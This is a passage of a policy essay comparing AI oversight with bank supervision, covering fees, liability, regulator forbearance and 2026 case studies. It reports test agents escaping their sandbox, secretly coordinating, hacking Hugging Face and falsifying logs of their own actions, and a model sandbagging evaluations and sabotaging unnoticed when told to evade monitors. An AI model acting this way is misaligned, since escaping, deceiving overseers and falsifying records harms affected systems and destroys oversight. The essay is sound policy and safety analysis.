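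The size of a disaster may be easier to estimate than its probability. Since 2017 the US Treasury has required most terrorism insurers to estimate each year what they would lose in a hypothetical attack. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centers in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider, and estimated losses in an earlier scenario involving nuclear plants totaled more than $240 billion. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI. The terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year, but they concede that an AI catastrophe could be much larger and could set off others. A risk-priced fee would also require an estimate of the disaster's probability, which the exercise doesn't provide because it assumes that the attack happens.

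### Harms that no fund could cover

If the government saved the whole $1 billion fee from the developer in the example each year, it would take 1,000 years to collect $1 trillion, ignoring interest. Trout's program would spend the money on research instead of saving it, so taxpayers would have to compensate the victims, as they probably would without the program. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from nuclear accidents, finding that only governments can reliably pay in full once claims exceed what private companies can cover.

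A government could also limit what developers owe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a similar layered federal backstop for AI. That would make compensation more certain, but liability would give developers no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap, just as it gives them none to prevent harm they cannot pay for. A risk-priced fee would have to cover the harm above the cap as well.

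Human extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Trout notes that governments are judgment-proof in this case too, so the fee's only purpose would be deterrence. It could still deter, because the developer pays it before anything happens, but even a tiny risk would require an unworkably large fee. If a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure that US agencies have used to judge safety rules, the deaths of 8 billion people would be valued at $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance each year would then require a yearly fee of $80 billion, more than the developer in the example is worth. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so for this kind of risk, limiting what developers may do makes more sense than charging a fee.

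### Small developers

A start-up worth $1 billion that trained an equally dangerous model would create the same expected harm of $1 billion a year. Its expected liability would be only $1 million, so it would have even less reason to be careful than the larger developer. A fee covering the full expected harm would equal the start-up's entire value. A discount for small developers would keep it in business by charging it less for the same risk.

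Most start-ups do not train such models. Hassabis would exempt any developer whose models fall below the frontier on a set of regularly updated benchmarks. This test is better than company size because it exempts small companies only if their models are less capable. For the rare small developer with a frontier model, a supervisor could require the safeguard itself, perhaps with a subsidy, and charge only a small fee.

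Private insurance could also favor large companies. If insurers exclude AI catastrophes, Trout expects Google and Microsoft to insure themselves, while smaller rivals would go without cover or pay very high premiums. He prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its customers. It could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a competitor. But the large developers would still have the most expertise and the most money at stake, so they might write safety standards to suit their own systems.

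### When a payment looks like permission

In economic terms, a risk-priced fee is meant to be permission. A developer that expects to earn $3 billion from a model and pays $1 billion for the expected harm may go ahead, because the gain exceeds the cost. But the people who might die have not agreed to this and would receive none of the fee while they were alive. The developer's staff could also come to treat a danger as a budget item when they would once have argued about whether to release the model.

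A bank that pays the FDIC's highest premium rate gains no right to stay open, and its supervisor can still restrict or close it. An AI law could likewise specify that paying the fee is no defense against a suspension order or a claim for damages. An indemnity program would need an exception, because its purpose is to take over some claims for damages, but it could refuse to cover a developer that had skipped a required test or concealed an incident.

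Governments can also come to rely on the money. A supervisor funded by a fee on each training run would lose income if it ordered a developer to stop training. Setting the budget in advance and dividing its cost among the developers, as New York does, avoids this. Any extra charge for risk could then go to a separate fund that the supervisor does not control.

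## Would AI supervisors act when a trigger is reached, and would developers take more risk?

An AI supervisor would probably have stronger reasons to delay than a bank supervisor, because there are only a few frontier developers, governments use their models, and most of the people who understand the technology work for them. So far, developers have mostly supervised themselves. In June 2026, OpenAI staff let a test continue two weeks before the company's agents broke into another firm's systems. In August, OpenAI slowed its own training when a new model approached the most serious threshold in its safety framework, but it released the model less than four weeks later. The US government has shown that it can act abruptly, by issuing an unpublished order that led Anthropic to take two models offline.

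### Reasons to wait

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. The FDIC can often sell a failed bank to one of thousands of others, but few companies could replace a leading AI model that a supervisor suspends. Having so few developers makes close supervision easier, since a permanent team could work at each company. But governments were slower to close failing banks when the rest of the banking system was weak, and if three of five AI developers were in trouble, that would be most of the industry. This is plausible, since within weeks of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

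Rivalry also gives AI supervisors a stronger reason to wait than bank supervisors had. Closing an insolvent thrift did not help another country, whereas a US supervisor who stops a US developer cannot stop its Chinese competitors. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which Khan analyses, lists geopolitical considerations among the factors that should inform decisions about the pace of AI. Competition at home matters too, because every developer that was behind would argue to a supervisor that a rival's weaker safeguards justified relaxing its own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival.

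Governments also want to use the models they would have to restrict. The Pentagon has pushed for broader access to Anthropic's models, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. Countries without frontier developers of their own worry instead about losing access. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article, cites research which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. A foreign developer might release its next model later in the UK if a British supervisor was strict with it.

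Bank examiners can recalculate a capital ratio from the loan files, but an AI supervisor would have to rely on companies for much of its method as well as its data. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would develop its measurements with the companies it tests. Khan thinks some industry input is unavoidable but wants the public body to publish its methods, have them independently validated and keep the final say.

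Hiring raises a similar problem. Khan expects staff to move between the companies and the regulator because few people elsewhere have the necessary experience, and recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods. The blueprint proposes neither. The comparison of state and federal bank examiners found no sign that hopes of an industry job made examiners lenient, so the risk of leniency may be smaller than it looks. A long cooling-off period would also deter people the regulator badly needs.

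Some of the reasons bank supervisors delayed are weaker in AI. Suspending a model does not oblige the government to repay deposits, so an empty insurance fund cannot prevent it. A suspension is also easier to reverse than a bank closure. Waiting may let a weak bank earn enough to recover, but it makes a dangerous model safer only if the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards. But an AI supervisor will often have only a forecast of harm to justify an order, and bank examiners found it hardest to act in that position.

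### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents running those models got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from Axios.

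| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages on an internal service and used it to reach the internet, although OpenAI had disabled both | An internal team noticed some of this late in the month |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
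| July 4–8 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff closed some gaps and rebuilt it, and testing resumed |
| July 8–12 | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests |
| July 13–19 | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on July 19 led staff to start stopping the tests |
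| July 20–21 | | OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

OpenAI had several warnings, but the people who could act on them did not have all the information. According to the company, the leaders who handled the July 5 security incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors similarly had warnings on file but were unclear about who should decide.

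No outside supervisor was in a position to intervene. A duty to report might not have changed that, because the deadline depends on when the developer recognizes an incident. If the June 27 alert had started the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour clock, the government would have known by June 30, eleven days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. If the clock had started on July 20, the report would have arrived after the attack was over.

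OpenAI's remedy resembles the presumed measures in section 38. When its monitors raise their most severe kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. The rule is sensible because employees who are unsure can no longer wait. But nobody outside OpenAI enforces it, and the company decides which alerts count as severe.

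METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the best outside account. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that earlier accounts had assumed only one or two agents were involved. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, though only on a small scale, so a supervisor could not safely rely on such logs as it would on a bank's accounts.

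METR had good access, but OpenAI set the terms. OpenAI's staff chose the dates to be covered, and the review excluded the earlier training incidents, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and the company's planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the company removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and it acknowledges that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings. Bank examiners do not face this dilemma, because a bank cannot refuse to let them in next time.

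There was also political pressure in the opposite direction. In the week after OpenAI disclosed its role, chief executive Sam Altman was in Washington pressing for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

The legal response came later. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California sued on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. By then OpenAI had released a more capable model. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Commission may first have to decide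 whether the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

Existing criminal law may not fit the case either. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* cites the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who points out that hacking offences require someone to have acted knowingly and that OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone. A civil suit avoids some of that difficulty and may make developers more careful, but it is a poor substitute for a supervisor who could have stopped the test in June.

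### What OpenAI did when a model reached "Critical"

Under OpenAI's framework, if a model reaches "Critical" cyber ability, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. The company's leadership makes the final decision, though the board can reverse it. An internal advisory group makes recommendations but cannot block or delay a decision.

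On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. It paused only the Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It had also stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the break-in, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI restarted a large run on August 28. On September 1, it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

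Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. The rule requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did strengthen isolation, monitoring and its defences against misuse, and said what those measures had to achieve for Astra, so it could argue that work under the new controls was allowed. But in 2025 OpenAI had said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it was still rewriting the document in mid-August. The company was deciding what the standard required while its model was reaching the threshold, which a bank close to 2 percent capital cannot do.

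The timing of the rating mattered too. While OpenAI only suspected that Astra was Critical, it could treat the full halt as not yet required. By the time it was sure, it had also concluded that the safeguards were good enough. A bank does something similar when it admits a loan is bad on the day it raises new capital. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the rating on purpose, and it disclosed its suspicion quickly. In July, some safety experts had already taken the break-in as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached Critical, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved in the break-in, one level lower, at High. The experts and OpenAI may have disagreed about whether Hugging Face was well enough defended, or about whether the actions of hundreds of cooperating agents are good evidence of what a single model can do.

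OpenAI's response was expensive. The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the activity it monitors. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released Astra in stages and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company also acted about as fast as a law might have required. Under the FRONTIER Act, the exchange of reports after a verifier finds a deficiency would take 30 days and might not lead to an order.

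It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. In tests without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs on very hard tasks, and Astra never did. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests meant to trick it into prohibited cyber work, up from 59 percent for Sol. But if attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, although there are further safeguards behind them. Monitoring is one of OpenAI's main protections against another break-in, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

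That protection already needed more work in September, when an internal OpenAI model used a network error to gain limited internet access. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company paused some training again. This suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to pause training, but that several weeks of repairs had not fully solved the problem.

Outside tests later supported the Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The results came out on December 1, so a supervisor who waited for such confirmation before acting would have been 89 days late, counting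 from GPT-6 Astra's release.

OpenAI's rivals did not slow down with it. In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It launched new models on September 1, the day OpenAI announced the Critical rating (blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, 2026). There is no evidence that this hurried OpenAI's release, but such competition puts a developer that pauses alone at a disadvantage.

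A bank loses depositors when a supervisor calls it weak, but a developer may gain customers from a rating that shows how capable its model is. OpenAI had little to lose by announcing the rating, because it also decided the rating's consequences. Such openness may not last. If a Critical rating automatically led to a six-month suspension, developers would have a strong reason to avoid one.

### When a missed deadline means approval

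Rules can also let a developer proceed when the supervisor is late. OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The California initiative that Oldham abandoned had the same default. Under Section 38, by contrast, an undercapitalized bank may not grow until its supervisor accepts its plan.

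Suppose CAISI can evaluate four models a month and developers submit six. Under automatic approval, two models a month would be released untested, and developers could increase that number by submitting several at once. Khan suggests replacing automatic approval with a limited extension, which would help with a brief rush but not with a permanent shortage. If CAISI had an extra month for each model, the queue would grow by two models a month until the extensions began to run out, and then two a month would again be released untested.

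A permanent shortage requires more evaluators. Khan reports that a draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year, and thinks the harder problem is paying enough to attract scarce experts. A fee for each evaluation would let the budget grow with the workload, though hiring experienced staff would still take time. Anthropic has proposed a stronger rule, under which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. But if no model could be released until the evaluator had finished, officials could block a company they disliked by working slowly. A safer default might be to keep the model off the market for a fixed extension, then require the supervisor to explain to a court why it needed longer.

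The order in which changes take effect can also cause delay. OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress override state laws on frontier safety. Khan warns that if this happens before CAISI has working tests, there could be years with neither state rules nor functioning federal ones. Settling definitions can take just as long. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, but by June 2026 it was still not settled which incidents companies have to report.

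### Why developers might take more risk

AI developers have no equivalent of insured deposits, but they can still expect others to bear part of their losses. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could release a model early, with a 95 percent chance of gaining $2 billion and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster that bankrupts the company.

| Developer's position | Expected gain | Expected loss to owners | Net |
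|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no rescue expected | $1.9 billion | $2.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Healthy, owners expect to keep half after a rescue | $1.9 billion | $1.25 billion | +$0.65 billion |
| Almost bankrupt already | $1.9 billion | Almost nothing | About +$1.9 billion |

A government could try to remove the hope of rescue by promising in advance to keep essential services running but leave the owners with nothing. The promise would be hard to believe if the government depended on the developer's models. The problem in the last row is harder to fix, because a nearly bankrupt developer gambles for the same reason as an insolvent bank, even if nobody offers a rescue. A supervisor could require more frequent testing when a developer has only a few months of cash left. Unlike most AI indicators, remaining cash can be checked by an auditor, but this trigger would rarely apply to a developer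 with a rich parent company.

An indemnity has a similar effect if the government charges too little for it. Excluding developers that skip required tests helps only if someone can tell whether developers ran the tests properly.

Legal protection for compliant firms can remove their incentive to buy safeguards that the rules don't require. In the example from the previous section, a developer that halves its chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster saves $25 million a year in expected liability, so it would pay $20 million for a safeguard that did this. But if the law protected any developer that followed an official checklist, and the safeguard was not on it, the developer would save nothing by buying it. OpenAI's blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors", but Khan notes that it does not explain how liability would work. Courts could treat compliance as evidence of care and not as a complete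 defence. However, developers would then gain less by accepting supervision, and liability would still be limited to what the company is worth.

Developers may also hurry to finish training models before a limit applies. If a legislature gave six months' notice, AI time horizons could more than triple before the rule took effect, at the rate METR measured in November. A law could prevent some of this rush by also covering models that had already been trained, but developers would object, with some justification, that the training broke no rule at the time. A badly designed limit can also give developers a reason to release models sooner. Lorica describes proposals that would make developers release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research, and he doubts that public use would reveal the relevant risks.

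Developers might also hide results that would trigger action. Under OpenAI's blueprint, companies would write their own transparency reports and decide what to leave out for security or commercial reasons. The annual audit would check whether a company followed its framework, not whether its omissions were justified. Khan would have developers file a complete version confidentially with a regulator. That would give the regulator the omitted results, but it would not help if the developer never ran the test.

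Whistleblowers could reveal that, and Khan thinks protections for them would be among the easiest parts to legislate. The blueprint protects people who report "severe risks" but does not define the term, so employees could not be sure they were covered. Outside auditors would have a conflict of interest if developers chose and paid them. Lorica compares them to the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before 2008 and were paid by the banks that created those securities. Khan suggests that the government could do the testing itself, since there are only five developers.

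### When a supervisor acts for the wrong reasons

A government with the power to stop a dangerous model could also use it to punish a company for something else. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order.

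The government may have had a good reason for the order, since it was reportedly concerned about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's cyber abilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But the order followed a months-long dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or broad domestic surveillance. Nothing public proves that the order was retaliation, but the government has not published it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes, so outsiders cannot rule retaliation out.

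The episode gives some support to ARI's claim that the administration blocks models on unspecified criteria, although these models were already in use. It also suggests that forbearance may not be the only danger. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and OpenAI does not mention a comparable federal order in its accounts of what followed. There may have been no need for one, since the main model involved was never available to customers. But without a published threshold, nobody can check whether the government held both companies to the same standard.

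Favouritism can also be built into a test, where it can be harder to see than in an order. Khan warns that whoever designs the official test for self-improving AI will decide what counts as dangerous, and large developers are likely to have the most influence over it. They could support a test that their own models pass easily, or audits that cost a start-up far more in proportion to its size. Public consultation and a written reason for each change would make this harder to hide, but would also slow the frequent updates these tests need.

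Britain could face similar problems. In October 2026, its government proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalize those that refused. Smith complains that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine it.

Published triggers would limit abuse as well as delay. If the law specified the result that justifies a suspension, a company below that threshold could cite it in court, and friends in government could not protect a company that had crossed it. The official who ordered a suspension should also have no role in buying AI for the military. Some evidence would have to stay secret, because publishing a way round a model's safeguards would help attackers, but the government could still show it to the company and a judge.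 These protections would mean little if officials could use export controls to the same effect when a company had not reached the trigger, so the law would also have to stop them from using other powers this way.
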